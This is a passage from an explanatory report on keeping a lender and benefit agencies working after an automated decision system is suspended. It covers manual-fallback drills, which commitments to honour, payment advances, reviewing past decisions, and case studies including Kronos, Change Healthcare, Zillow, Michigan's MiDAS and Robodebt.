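In return, the lender knows the manual path works. If a letter template breaks or a password expires, an underwriter finds out that day, when it affects 60 people and the AI is still running. The lender also learns the underwriters' normal speed and error rate. It should rotate the work so that each underwriter spends one day in eight on manual files. If the same five people handled all of them, the other 35 would be out of practice.

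There is only weak evidence that working without AI on 5% of cases would preserve the judgment of the lender's underwriters. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study, found that when a hospital put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, the doctors' detection rate in the other rooms didn't decline. But doctors in the Polish clinics also did 47% of colonoscopies without AI after its introduction. If their skill really did fall, working without AI almost half the time failed to protect it, and there is little reason to expect 5% to do better. The audits may give the underwriters more useful practice, because each of them judges an average of five files a day without the AI's answer.

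A 5% share also doesn't show that the team can cope with the full load, so the lender has to test that separately. Going from 60 files a day to 480 is an eightfold increase. Amazon's fallback worked for months until every server needed it at once.

### A realistic drill

Planned hospital outages can be much easier to handle than unplanned ones. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes one that began at two in the morning and lasted about 90 minutes, with notice to every department. The hospital had 1,936 inpatients, but staff issued only 22 prescriptions on the emergency system, each taking just under 19 minutes on average. The outage showed that the emergency system worked, but not what would happen at a busier time, such as eleven on a Monday morning.

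*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a better question, which is whether the institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. If the lender ran this drill, 2,160 applications would be waiting after three days, the oldest for 1.8 days, but the AI could decide them as soon as the drill ended because nothing is wrong with it. The lender could start with an afternoon, then try a full day, and attempt 72 hours once those go well.

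The drill should work as follows:

1. Only the risk officer, the compliance officer and one engineer know the date. They choose it at random, and weekends and the end of the month are included.
2. The engineer trips the real breaker. Real applications go to the underwriters and into the hold, and the website changes as it would in an emergency.
3. The head of underwriting records how many people are working on files after one hour, after four hours and on each following morning.
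4. Other underwriters later decide a random sample of the files again, without seeing the first decision.
5. Someone accounts for every application that arrived during the drill, including any that staff recorded outside the main system.
6. The risk officer ends the drill early if a real incident begins, or if an applicant would otherwise miss a legal deadline or lose a house purchase.

The time to full staffing can matter as much as the team's speed. Suppose ten underwriters are free on the first day, 25 on the second and all 40 on the third. They decide 120, 300 and 480 files, or 900 in total, instead of the 1,440 they would have decided with all 40 from the start. That leaves 2,700 applications waiting at the end instead of 2,160. Underwriters are usually unavailable because they are on leave or their manager won't release them from other work. In a real suspension, the lender will also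 need some of them to review the AI's past decisions.

The error rate takes more work to measure. If the lender rechecks 200 files and finds mistakes in 4%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, so a sample that size can reveal a serious decline but not a small one. Rechecking 750 files would narrow the margin to about 1.4 points either way, but would take more than 60 days of an underwriter's time. The lender would do better to recheck 200 files after each drill and combine the results over a year or two.

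A benefit agency has to be more careful, because even a short delay can leave someone without food. It could limit the drill to renewals that aren't due for another two weeks, which would still give staff a realistic number of real cases.

If a firm discovers that its fallback is fictional, Shelby wants it to treat this as a finding of the highest importance. A milder failure should also change the plan. If the drill shows that the team can decide only 300 applications a day, the lender will reach the 30-day limit on day 40 instead of day 50 and will need to redo every calculation that uses 480.

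## Which commitments survive and how to honour them

While the people in the lender's queue wait for an answer, others already have one and have acted on it. One borrower has signed for a $9,000 loan and ordered a car, and a benefit claimant's rent leaves their account on the day the monthly payment arrives. Removing the AI may also remove the software that works out what an institution owes these people and sends the money.

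### Six kinds of commitment

A person's claim is stronger the more the institution has promised and the less the law lets it withdraw. The table lists claims from strongest to weakest, although local law can change the order.

| Kind | Example | While the AI is out |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | A loan the borrower has signed but not received | Pay once an underwriter has checked the file |
| Recurring entitlement | A monthly benefit | Keep paying |
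| Communicated approval | A loan offer the applicant hasn't accepted | Keep it open while an underwriter checks it |
| Conditional offer | A mortgage rate that holds if the loan closes within 30 days | Keep the terms and extend the date |
| Statement made by a chatbot | "You can claim the discount later" | Honour it for people who reasonably relied on it, and correct it for everyone else |
| Mere expectation | A loyal customer's pending application | Decide it like any other |

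A lender normally remains bound by a signed contract when its own software fails, unless the contract provides otherwise. It also can't easily escape a bad bargain by blaming the software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange let automated trades go through at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled them. Singapore's highest court held that the exchange had broken its contract with the customer who profited.

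The leading American case on recurring entitlements is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on during an appeal. An agency that has lost its AI has learned nothing about whether a claimant still qualifies, so the loss is not a ground for stopping payments. But in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government end disability benefits before a full hearing. Food benefits run for a fixed period, and a state generally can't keep paying them after it expires unless the household renews. An agency that plans to pay past that date needs legal permission, which it should arrange before an emergency.

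A communicated approval is a weaker commitment. In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, a lender can usually withdraw an offer if the withdrawal reaches the applicant before they accept. Some offers have more protection. For instance, the Mortgage Credit Directive makes a mortgage offer binding on the lender throughout any reflection period that an EU country gives borrowers.

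The lender could therefore probably withdraw its 600 open offers, but unless the fault is severe, most of them are sound. Its underwriters can check them all in ten working hours, though they will make 600 fewer decisions on new applications as a result. The lender should disable online signing for each offer until it has been checked, because otherwise about 20 more people an hour will sign contracts that the lender must honour. It should also extend each offer's expiry date by the length of the delay.

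A rate lock is a conditional offer. The mortgage lender promises to hold an interest rate for a set period if it approves the loan and the loan closes in time. Regulation Z, the federal rule on loan disclosures, requires the lender's estimate to show whether the rate is locked and when the lock ends. The form does not extend the lock if the lender causes a delay. If the lock expires while a $300,000 application waits and rates rise from 6% to 6.5%, the borrower will pay about $98 more a month for 30 years. The lender should extend the lock at its own expense because the borrower did not cause the delay.

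The best-known case about a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly answered that passengers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answer. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

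The tribunal based this on negligent misrepresentation, not a broken contract, so the claim depended on Moffatt having reasonably relied on the answer. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, but the reasoning is a useful guide. If the lender finds that its chatbot has been promising approvals, it should save the transcripts and write to everyone affected that day, before more of them act on the promise.

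An expectation alone isn't a commitment, though the person who holds it may feel just as let down. *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) concerned a teacher whose college didn't renew his one-year contract. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a benefit only if the person has more than "a unilateral expectation" of it. A customer who has borrowed from the lender five times is entitled to a decision on the sixth application, but not to an approval.

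### A register people can read without the AI

Staff can't honour a commitment they can't find. The lender needs a commitment register, which is a list of everything it owes, in a form that staff can open when the automated decision path is down. For each commitment, it should give:

- the person's contact details and the account that last received a payment
- the amount, the due date and the contract or award behind it
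- for recurring payments, the last few amounts and the facts behind each
- anything that must happen first, such as a valuation
- what goes wrong if the money is late

Perez recommends keeping essential records where an AI agent can't change or delete them, with offline copies, and testing that staff can restore them. If the lender copies its records nightly, a copy could miss up to 480 signed loans, because twenty borrowers sign each hour. An hourly copy would miss at most 20. To test the register, staff could pick 20 entries at random each month and prepare the payments from the register alone.

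### Paying the last known amount

When an agency can't calculate a recurring payment, the simplest method is to pay the same amount as last time and correct it later. Thousands of employers did this after December 11, 2021, when ransomware took down part of Kronos, a service that records working hours. Government Technology cites a hospital's statement that the outage affected 15,000 employers. They still owed wages but had lost the software they used to work out the amounts, and a benefit agency that has suspended its AI has the same problem.

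UMass Memorial Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran its next payroll on hours from an earlier period, according to Cybersecurity Dive. NPR's *Hackers disrupt payroll for thousands of employers* reports that the city of Cleveland either used scheduled hours or repeated earlier paychecks. People were paid, but anyone who had worked overtime or holidays could be underpaid, and the outage covered Christmas. Becker's Hospital Review's *11 hospitals with payment problems since Kronos attack* reports that a nurses' union alleged a Montana hospital had paid 257 nurses incorrectly three times in a row. WGLT (2022) reports a lawsuit on behalf of workers at a Pittsburgh hospital over missing overtime and holiday pay.

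Federal law required employers to make up the shortfalls once they could, which took a long time. The University of Utah's *Kronos service outage and impacts* (2022) logs one employer's announcements. In the first week, the university promised that paychecks would arrive on time, admitted that some would be wrong, and urged staff to write down their hours. Staff resumed using Kronos on February 1, but corrections to earlier pay were still to come in separate checks. Errors that crossed the new year also affected tax forms. If a December overpayment wasn't corrected by the end of the month, the employee would have tax withheld on money they had to give back.

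Another university, UCSB, decided not to load its records from the outage back into Kronos. It hadn't collected the daily hours that Kronos needs to work out overtime, so the import would have triggered wrong calculations. An agency should therefore decide beforehand which facts its AI will need afterwards, and in what form, and have staff collect them that way from the first day.

Overpaid workers had to return the money. *Health systems overpaid staff, and they want the money back*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a nurse's aide who owed more than $1,000 and learned that deductions would start on August 11, eight months after the attack. The aide had probably spent the money by then.

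Repeating the same payments also gets less accurate every month. Suppose an agency pays 10,000 people and 4% of them have a change of circumstances each month. It makes about 400 wrong payments in the first month, 800 in the second and 1,200 in the third, or 2,400 in total.

If an AI has been miscalculating benefits for six weeks, the last payment may be wrong, so the agency should repeat the last amount from before the fault began. The employers didn't need this precaution because Kronos's figures were sound until it stopped. For anyone who started receiving benefits after the fault began, a caseworker has to calculate the amount by hand.

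### One claimant's account

Suppose a benefit pays $900 a month minus half of what the claimant earns. A claimant who earns $600 a month receives a $600 benefit. The agency suspends its AI from March to May and repeats that payment each month. In April the claimant gets extra shifts and earns $1,000. In May the employer closes and the claimant earns nothing. The claimant reports both changes on the day they happen, but no one reads the reports until June.

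| Month | Earnings | Owed | Paid | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $600 | $600 | $600 | none |
| April | $1,000 | $400 | $600 | $200 too much |
| May | $0 | $900 | $600 | $300 too little |

Over the three months the agency owed $1,900 and paid $1,800, so it could settle the account in June with $100. But the claimant would have lived through May on two-thirds of the benefit, and would then repay April's $200 all at once while out of work.

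A fairer method treats the two errors separately. The agency pays the missing $300 immediately, since it has already made the claimant wait. It then decides whether to write off the $200 at public expense or recover it from the claimant. If it recovers the money, the pace matters. For American food benefits, states generally have to recover overpayments even when the agency made the mistake, but they may deduct no more than 10% of the benefit each month, or $10 if that is more. Under that limit, the claimant would repay the $200 in monthly instalments of $90, $90 and $20.

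The claimant should bear the $200 only if they knew about the change and didn't report it. The agency therefore has to give a dated receipt for every report, on paper if necessary. Otherwise it can't tell a claimant whose report got lost in the outage from one who hid a pay rise.

Most of the harm in this case came from the unread report in May, and preventing that takes few staff. If 10,000 claimants report 400 changes a month and half of those would raise a payment, one caseworker handling 12 a day can process those 200 in 17 days. The agency should handle these first. It should warn claimants whose reports would lower a payment that they may have to repay the difference, and process those reports later.

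### Advances based on past averages

Some payments vary too much for the payer to repeat the previous amount. A hospital, for example, bills for different patients every month. If the payer can't process the hospital's claims, it can advance an average payment and deduct it from later claims.

The US government did this after a ransomware attack in February 2024 on Change Healthcare, a company that passes medical claims between hospitals and insurers. Again, AI wasn't the cause. The advances still provide evidence for the design of a breaker, because they show how well a simple formula works when nobody can calculate what each hospital is owed. CMS's *Change Healthcare/Optum Payment Disruption (CHOPD) Accelerated Payments to Part A Providers* (2024) sets out the formula:

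> largest advance = Medicare claims paid from August to October 2023 ÷ 3

A hospital that had received $2.7 million in those three months could get up to $900,000. CMS then kept everything it would have paid on the hospital's new claims until it had recovered the advance or 90 days had passed, and demanded any balance on day 91. Applicants had to certify, among other things, that they couldn't submit claims and hadn't found enough money elsewhere.

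By mid-June, CMS had advanced more than $2.55 billion to over 4,200 hospitals and similar providers, and had made 4,722 advances worth over $717 million to doctors and other suppliers. It had recovered more than 96% of the total (CMS, 2024).

That is an excellent recovery rate, but the advances often did not match what hospitals had lost. *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025) describes research on nearly 4,400 hospitals, of which only 11% applied for and received an advance. Medicare income at those hospitals fell by an average of 66% over the first six weeks, a loss of roughly 28 days' income. An advance of 30 days' income was therefore close to right on average, but wrong for most individual hospitals. *CMS Overpaid Many Hospitals After Change Healthcare Cyberattack, While Hundreds Missed Out* (Asser, 2025) reports that about a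 third received at least $1 million more than they had lost, and another third received less than their losses. The median hospital had a surplus of $314,302.

Another 312 hospitals with meaningful losses got nothing. They were more likely to be rural and outside the large hospital groups. The researchers think the need to apply may have deterred hospitals with few administrative staff, and they recommend that CMS use its own current data to find providers in trouble. An institution with a good commitment register could use it on the first day to find everyone whose usual payment hasn't gone out, pay them a small advance without an application, and ask for evidence only from those who need more.

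CMS could withhold 100% of later payments because hospitals had a backlog of claims to submit once the system worked again. A family has no backlog, so an agency that advanced a month's benefit and then kept the whole next payment would only postpone the month without income.

### Cut-offs, penalties and who releases the money

Scheduled software in an automated decision path may also end a benefit when a renewal form is late, charge a fee for a missed instalment, report the borrower to a credit bureau, or cancel an offer on day 30. If the AI normally reads the forms, the software will treat forms that arrive after the breaker trips as missing. If 300 renewal forms reach the agency each day and the software ends unrenewed benefits once a month, then after 30 days without the AI it could cut off 9,000 people who had sent their forms on time.

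Staff should therefore do the following:

1. List every scheduled job that can end a payment, add a charge, or let an offer expire.
2. Suspend each one that depends on information the AI would have processed.
3. Move each affected deadline back by the length of the suspension, and tell the people concerned.
4. Before switching a job on again, run it without letting it act, and have someone read the list of people it would affect.

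Without the third step, every overdue cut-off would take effect on the first night after the restart.

The lender also needs people who may release money by hand, with limits high enough to cover the amounts due. When the breaker trips, the lender has 30 signed loans awaiting payment and 600 open offers, 80% of which are normally signed. If underwriters confirm them all, it will have to pay out $4.59 million on 510 loans within about two days. After that, the underwriters approve about 240 loans a day, so payouts fall to about $1.7 million a day. If the treasury manager may release only $1 million a day without approval from the finance director, who is on holiday, the lender will break contracts even though it has the money to pay.

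The register should name at least two people on each shift who can release payments, and payments above a set amount should need a second signature. Outages also create opportunities for fraud, so staff should pay only into the account listed in the register. If someone asks to change that account, staff should phone the payee on the number already on file.

### When there are more promises than places

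England's 2020 exam grades are a case in which an institution couldn't honour every commitment. After the pandemic cancelled exams, the exam regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to set A-level grades, on which most English students' university places depend. The model was a formula that few people would now call AI, but it decided cases automatically and people acted on the results. On August 17, four days after students got their results, the government replaced the model's grades with schools' estimates wherever those were higher.

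University offers are conditional on grades, so changing the grades changed who met the conditions. UCAS (2020), the admissions service, counted 160,000 students in England whose grades rose. About 100,000 already had a place at their first choice. Of the rest, about 15,000 now qualified for a first-choice university that had rejected them, and 90% of these students had chosen one of the more selective universities. But those universities had already given places to other people.

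Offers were hardest to honour in medicine because the government limits the number of places. According to the Medical Schools Council's *A statement on admissions to medical and dental schools in 2020* (2020), medical schools had accepted applicants who fell one or two grades short of their offers after the original results, and had largely filled their places by the time the grades changed.

Donelan (2020), the universities minister, ranked the commitments in a letter three days after the reversal. She said universities should honour every offer students had already accepted. They should also honour newly met offers wherever possible and, when a course was full, offer another course or a place the following year. Disadvantaged students should have priority for places that year. To add capacity, the government lifted the caps on medicine, dentistry, veterinary science and teacher training,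 with more funding for expensive subjects, as it announced in *Action agreed to support students into preferred universities*.

UCAS's *Students supported to return to preferred choices* (2020) reports that by September 11, 87% of the roughly 15,000 students had a place at their first or second choice or at a comparable university. Fewer than 10% had no place. This is a good result for three weeks' work, though some of the 87% settled for a comparable university instead of their first or second choice.

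Deferring places moved some of the shortage to the next year. Wonkhe's *Medical and dental places for 2021-22* reports that the government had to add 480 medical and 150 dental places in 2021, and paid for them from an existing grant, so other courses would lose out. The Department for Education said in its instructions for sharing out those places that applicants in 2021 shouldn't be disadvantaged. Somebody has to consider the people who haven't applied yet, because they can't object to a deferral.

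The lender would face this problem if it had $2 million left in a subsidized loan scheme and a correction to the scores made applicants seeking $3 million eligible. Donelan's order is a sensible start. The lender should keep its promises to those who have signed, even if the corrected scores would have put others ahead of them, because taking money back from one person to give it to another harms a second person. It should then lend to those who newly qualify, most urgent first, and offer the rest an ordinary loan at the subsidized rate if it can afford to. It should write this order down before anyone knows who will benefit.

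### When keeping a promise spreads the fault

Of these four cases, Zillow's is the closest to an AI failure. The American property website used pricing software to make offers on homes, which it bought, renovated and resold. People checked details before the company paid, according to Fortune (2021). On October 18, 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would sign no new purchase contracts that year, but would complete the purchases it had already signed and refer other sellers to an estate agent. It attributed the pause to a backlog of renovations and closings, not to the software.

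Two weeks later Zillow decided to close the business, blaming its inability to forecast house prices (Zillow, 2021). It owned 9,800 homes at that point and had contracts to buy 8,200 more (Fortune, 2021). Honouring those contracts meant paying prices it now believed were too high. It had already written off about $304 million on its stock of homes, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the last quarter, mostly on homes it hadn't bought yet. Spread over the 8,200 homes, that is about $29,000 to $32,000 each.

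Zillow (2022) reports that the actual write-downs for that quarter were $93 million, because homes sold for more than it had expected. It sold 8,353 homes, instead of the 5,000 or so it had forecast, and still ended the quarter with about 10,000, so it must have bought more than 8,000 during it. Zillow was lucky with the market, but it was right to complete the purchases even when it expected the larger loss. The pricing mistake was its own, and its sellers may have relied on the contract when they signed for their next home.

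Keeping a doubtful promise is usually right when any loss falls on the institution, but it can be wrong when the loss falls on the person it was made to or on someone else.

The lender should pay out the 30 loans it has already signed, worth $270,000. Under the fault that raises overturned decisions from 2% to 5%, an underwriter would disagree with one or two of them, compared with about one in normal times. Refusing to pay any of them would break about 28 sound contracts to avoid one extra doubtful loan of $9,000.

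If the AI has mixed up applicants' records, however, some of the 30 borrowers may have signed for loans they can't repay. Paying out would then harm the borrower. The underwriter should phone, explain the error, and offer a smaller loan or a free cancellation, with compensation for any deposit the borrower has lost. If the borrower insists on the contract, the lender needs legal advice before it refuses. For mortgages that the borrower hasn't signed yet, American law settles the matter, because Regulation Z requires a reasonable, good-faith finding that the borrower can repay before the loan closes. A lender that knows its AI was faulty can't rely on the AI's finding, so it has to make a new one. (Loans it has already paid out are a matter for the look-back.)

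Recurring commitments need a further check because each payment can repeat the fault. If a faulty AI raised a claimant's monthly benefit from $600 to $900, each payment would add $300 to a debt that the agency may later have to collect. A caseworker should review the file before the next payment date. If the increase was a mistake, the agency should lower only future payments, and only after giving notice, since the claimant may have good evidence for the higher amount.

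### Should the law require institutions to keep going?

Perez wants hospitals, banks and utilities to have a legal duty to sustain essential services when someone stops their AI. They would have to provide only a defined minimum, such as enough to triage patients, authorize payments or keep water flowing. Rules for each sector would set the level. Regulators would also need a plan to keep working without the systems they order stopped. Perez claims that neither continuity law nor AI law currently imposes such a duty.

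He is mostly right about AI law. The EU AI Act mentions backup plans only as one way a provider may make a high-risk system robust. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill now in Congress, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring a move to a backup or an earlier version, which falls short of a duty to serve anyone. India's draft guidance on fallbacks comes closer to such a duty but leaves firms considerable discretion.

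Perez's claim about continuity law is too broad. The evidence he cites is all American: the security rule for health records, the standards for the electricity grid and the banking regulators' handbook. None of these requires an institution to be able to work without AI. But the British rules on impact tolerances for financial firms apply whatever the cause of the disruption, so a London bank that couldn't make payments because it had suspended its AI could already be in breach, even though no rule mentions operating without AI. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has since January 2025 required financial firms to have a continuity policy for their critical functions when technology fails. Even in the United States, hospitals in Medicare must have an emergency plan that covers continuity of operations. The gap Perez describes does exist for many benefit agencies and for American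 lenders.

The strongest reason for a duty is that institutions save money by cutting the staff who could take over, while other people bear most of the harm when the AI stops. The Medicare advances also suggest that help improvised during a crisis tends to miss small and remote institutions.

The cost depends almost entirely on the minimum service the lender sets. The lender would need 100 underwriters instead of 40 to decide all 1,200 daily applications by hand. At $400 a day each, the extra 60 would cost about $8.8 million a year to cover a shutdown that may last a few days. Since nobody has a right to a new loan, a reasonable minimum would be to pay out signed loans, keep customers' accounts correct and handle urgent cases. The lender's present staff can do this.

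For a benefit agency, the minimum should be to continue existing payments and make emergency payments to people without food. Continuing payments is cheap. The agency with 10,000 claimants would pay out $18 million if it repeated an average payment of $600 for three months. If half of its 2,400 wrong payments were too high and the average error were $200, it would overpay $240,000. Even if it recovered none of that money, it would lose only 1.3% of the total. A duty with these minimums seems worth its cost for benefits, wages and payments, and hard to justify for new lending.

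A badly written duty could make people less safe, though. If a regulator fines an agency for late payments but not for wrong ones, managers will hesitate to trip the breaker and will leave a faulty AI running to stay within the rules. The duty, like impact tolerances, should cover mistakes as well as delays, and it should require regular tests of manual capacity.

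## Decisions the system made before it was stopped

When the breaker trips, the AI's earlier wrong decisions still stand. Some of the people it wrongly refused have given up on a car or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and some of those it wrongly approved have loans they can't repay. The look-back to find these people needs the same underwriters as the held applications.

With the higher CUSUM threshold, a fault that raises the share of decisions overturned from 2% to 5% runs for about 2.2 days before the breaker trips, and the AI makes about 2,640 decisions in that time. The underwriters would need five and a half days to redo them all, during which 6,600 new applications would arrive. They would overturn about 132 of the AI's decisions, compared with about 53 if the AI had no fault.

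### Dating the fault

A fault begins before the alarm, which goes off only once the lender has enough evidence of it. A first estimate of the start is the last time the audit total was zero before it climbed to the threshold. That estimate rests on only about 20 overturned decisions, so it can easily be wrong by half a day, or 600 decisions. The total can also fall back to zero after a fault has begun, which makes the estimate too late.

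The lender should therefore compare the estimate with its record of changes to the model, the rules and the data. If the total last stood at zero at noon on Tuesday, but a supplier changed its income field late on Monday night, the look-back should start on Monday night. Engineers can test this by checking saved applications from just before and just after the change. If no change explains the fault, the lender has to go back through its daily audits until the overturn rate looks normal, then start the look-back a day or two earlier to be safe.

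Milder faults leave more decisions to review. If the overturn rate rises only to 3%, the breaker takes about three weeks to trip, and by then the AI has made some 25,000 decisions. Reading them all would take the team 52 days.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of supposed welfare overpayments, shows how easily an institution can fail to search far enough back for affected decisions. *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes how the agency looked for debts that relied on a faulty method of estimating income. In February 2020, three months into the search, the agency added debts from the year before its online system launched, along with others it had missed. These additions contained more than 97,000 affected debts, nearly a fifth of the eventual total. The method was older than the software, and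 staff had already used it as a last resort before 2015.

The lender should also search by the date the AI acted, not the date of the application. Michigan's unemployment agency began deciding fraud cases by computer in October 2013, but the system re-examined six years of earlier claims. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the affected claims go back as far as 2007. The lender's overnight job that raises credit limits may likewise have used last week's faulty scores for people who applied years ago.

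### Finding the affected decisions

If the lender knows the cause, its underwriters can skip most of the files. Suppose the wrong income figures came from a supplier that covers a quarter of applicants, so only 660 of the 2,640 decisions used them. Engineers can correct the figures and run those 660 applications through the model again without sending out the results. If the decision changes for 80 of them, the underwriters can read those 80 in an hour and twenty minutes.

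Running the model again works here because the data were wrong and the model was sound. If the model itself had misjudged people, running it again would repeat the mistake, and the lender would need to compare its decisions with those of an earlier version or of human underwriters.

If nobody knows the cause, the underwriters should review the refusals first. There are normally about 1,320, which would take the whole team two and three-quarter days. The refused applicants applied before everyone in the hold, so first-come order puts them at the front. The held applications would wait less than three days longer, which is reasonable provided that urgent ones can still go ahead.

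### Stand, reverse or decide afresh

The lender can treat a past decision in three ways:

| Treatment | What it involves | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Let it stand | The lender leaves the decision in force | An approved loan the borrower can afford |
| Reverse it | The institution restores the earlier position without reading each file | A benefit the AI ended, or a debt or fee it imposed |
| Decide it afresh | An underwriter decides from the original documents, without seeing the AI's answer | A refused application |

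A decision can be reversed only if there is an earlier position to restore. If the AI ended someone's benefit, the agency can resume the payments. A refused borrower had only an undecided application, which somebody still has to decide. If the lender instead approved all 1,320 refused applications, it would lend $11.9 million, mostly to people a sound system would have refused.

A fresh decision also corrects the explanation. If the AI used the wrong income, the refusal letter probably gave a false reason, and the applicant may have acted on it.

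### The argument for an asymmetric rule

Under an asymmetric rule, decisions in a person's favour stand, while the institution reopens adverse ones without waiting for an appeal. The argument has five premises:

1. The institution chose the system and could check it. The applicant could do neither.
2. People act on a favourable decision in ways they can't easily undo, and the institution can usually bear the cost of a mistake better than they can.
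3. Hardly anyone is worse off when the institution replaces a wrong refusal with an approval.
4. Most people who receive a wrong adverse decision won't appeal.
5. The institution can find these people in its own records.

If these hold, taking back a favourable decision makes an innocent person bear the consequences of the institution's mistake, and waiting for appeals leaves most wrong refusals in place.

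Michigan provides strong evidence for the fourth premise. Michigan Public (2017) reports that appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period of automated decisions. The agency then reviewed the cases nobody had appealed and reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided. That is about 34,000 wrong findings, or about seven for every case that an appeal resolved.

Michigan's system and Robodebt also show what can happen when an agency does the opposite. Both looked back at favourable decisions, reopening payments that people had received years earlier. When the figures didn't match, the recipients had to explain why. Many Australians struggled to find payslips from that long ago.

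The rule can cost the lender money. If it lets all 1,320 approvals stand and underwriters would have overturned 5% of them, that is 66 loans, about 40 more than usual. Those extra loans are worth $360,000, and if a quarter of that is not repaid, the lender loses $90,000. A lender can afford this loss, but the rule still needs exceptions for cases where one of its premises does not hold.

The second premise, that the approval helped the borrower, may be false. If the AI confused two applicants' records, it may have lent $9,000 to someone who can't repay it. Cancelling the loan would make things worse, because the borrower has probably spent the money. The lender should keep the contract but ease its terms. At 12% interest over three years, the borrower pays $299 a month. Over five years without interest, the payment falls to $150, and the lender gives up about $1,760 in interest. To find these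 borrowers, underwriters have to read some approvals as well. They could start with the 10% of borrowers whose repayments take the largest share of their income. That is 132 files, or just over two hours' work.

The first premise fails if an applicant forged a payslip. The lender may then reopen the approval, but it needs evidence from that applicant's file and should hear the applicant's answer before it demands repayment. Neither the date of the decision nor a mismatch between two databases is evidence of fraud.

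**A scarce place.** The third premise fails when approving one person means refusing another. Suppose a faulty AI gives the last subsidized apartment to Ben when Ana should have had it. If Ben has already left his old home, the agency should let him stay because he relied on the decision, and give Ana the next apartment, with money for her rent until then. If it discovers the mistake an hour after writing to him, it can still give Ana the apartment and compensate Ben for any expense. But if the fault favoured one group over another, letting everyone keep their places preserves the discrimination, so the agency should create extra places before it accepts that result.

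### Why exchanges cancel so few trades

Stock exchanges have a much narrower rule for undoing mistakes. They can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, one with an obvious error in a term such as the price or the number of shares. When Knight Capital failed in 2012, a trade in a single stock priced at $25 or less generally had to be more than 10% away from the reference price, usually the last sale, to be cancelled. For an event that affected 20 or more stocks, the threshold was 30%. A trader had to ask for a review within 30 minutes.

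Knight's router had bought and sold 154 stocks by mistake, but the New York exchange cancelled trades in only six. Nearly all the others stood because their prices weren't extreme enough, even though nobody doubted that Knight had made them by accident. (Price bands now block most extreme trades during the main session before they happen.)

Exchanges value finality because trades depend on one another. Someone who bought shares from Knight at 9:40 may have sold them at 9:50, and cancelling the purchase would leave that person owing shares they no longer had. Traders would hesitate to buy in a crash if the exchange might later cancel their most profitable purchases. Finality also gives firms a reason to prevent mistakes, since they can't easily undo them.

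These reasons support letting loan approvals stand, since borrowers rely on them too. The lender could copy the exception by stating in its contracts that it may correct an obvious error within a day, such as a $90,000 loan to someone who asked for $9,000. This term has to be in place beforehand. Quoine lost its case over the cancelled cryptocurrency trades partly because its own terms made completed orders irreversible.

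The need for finality doesn't justify letting refusals stand, because nobody else's plans depend on an applicant being refused a loan. A 30-minute limit would also be unreasonable, because a refused applicant, unlike a trader who watches prices all day, has no way to see that the AI misread their income.

### Michigan's MiDAS

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, cost $47 million and decided on its own whether unemployed people had committed fraud. Like the other two systems described below, it applied fixed rules and was not an AI model in today's sense.

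One of the main errors was averaging a worker's earnings over the whole quarter. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then loses the job. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so the worker's truthful report of no earnings in the last eight weeks looks like a lie.

The agency stopped automated fraud decisions in August 2015, after nearly two years. University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. The agency then reviewed its past decisions in batches. In the first, it overturned 93% of 22,427 cases, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). People often quote that 93% as MiDAS's error rate, but the final figure for cases the computer decided alone was 85%.

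Many fraud determinations were wrong even when staff had been involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers cases that the computer had flagged and staff had worked on to some extent. The agency overturned 47.5% of the first 14,454 determinations it reviewed, and in 72% of those reversals it had originally averaged quarterly wages. Staff who start from the same wrong figure as the computer will repeat many of its mistakes.

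The review ended in August 2017, two years after the automation stopped. By then the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). A refund returns only what the state took, so it doesn't compensate someone who lost a home or went bankrupt because of the accusation.

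Compensation took much longer and reached few people. Claimants sued in September 2015, and the state argued that most of them were too late because the law gave them six months to act. The Michigan Star's *Michigan Court Approves $20 Million Unemployment Fraud Settlement* (2023) explains that after a 2019 state Supreme Court ruling, the case covered only people from whom the state had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015. The parties settled for $20 million in October 2022. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports that the court gave final approval on January 29, 2024, and that payments were to follow by the end of March. That July, 377 potential recipients still had to return a form or risk losing their payment (the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release*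 (2024)).

The settlement class had about 3,000 members, fewer than one in twelve of those wrongly accused. The rest were excluded mainly because the deadline ran from when the state took their money, whether or not they knew a computer had made a mistake. An institution that reopens its decisions should waive such deadlines for everyone in the look-back.

### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt made the same mistake with annual figures. It spread a recipient's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the recipient had reported for each one. If the recipient couldn't explain the difference, the system raised a debt. Before 2015, staff investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest files a year and could ask employers for records. The new scheme shifted that work to recipients.

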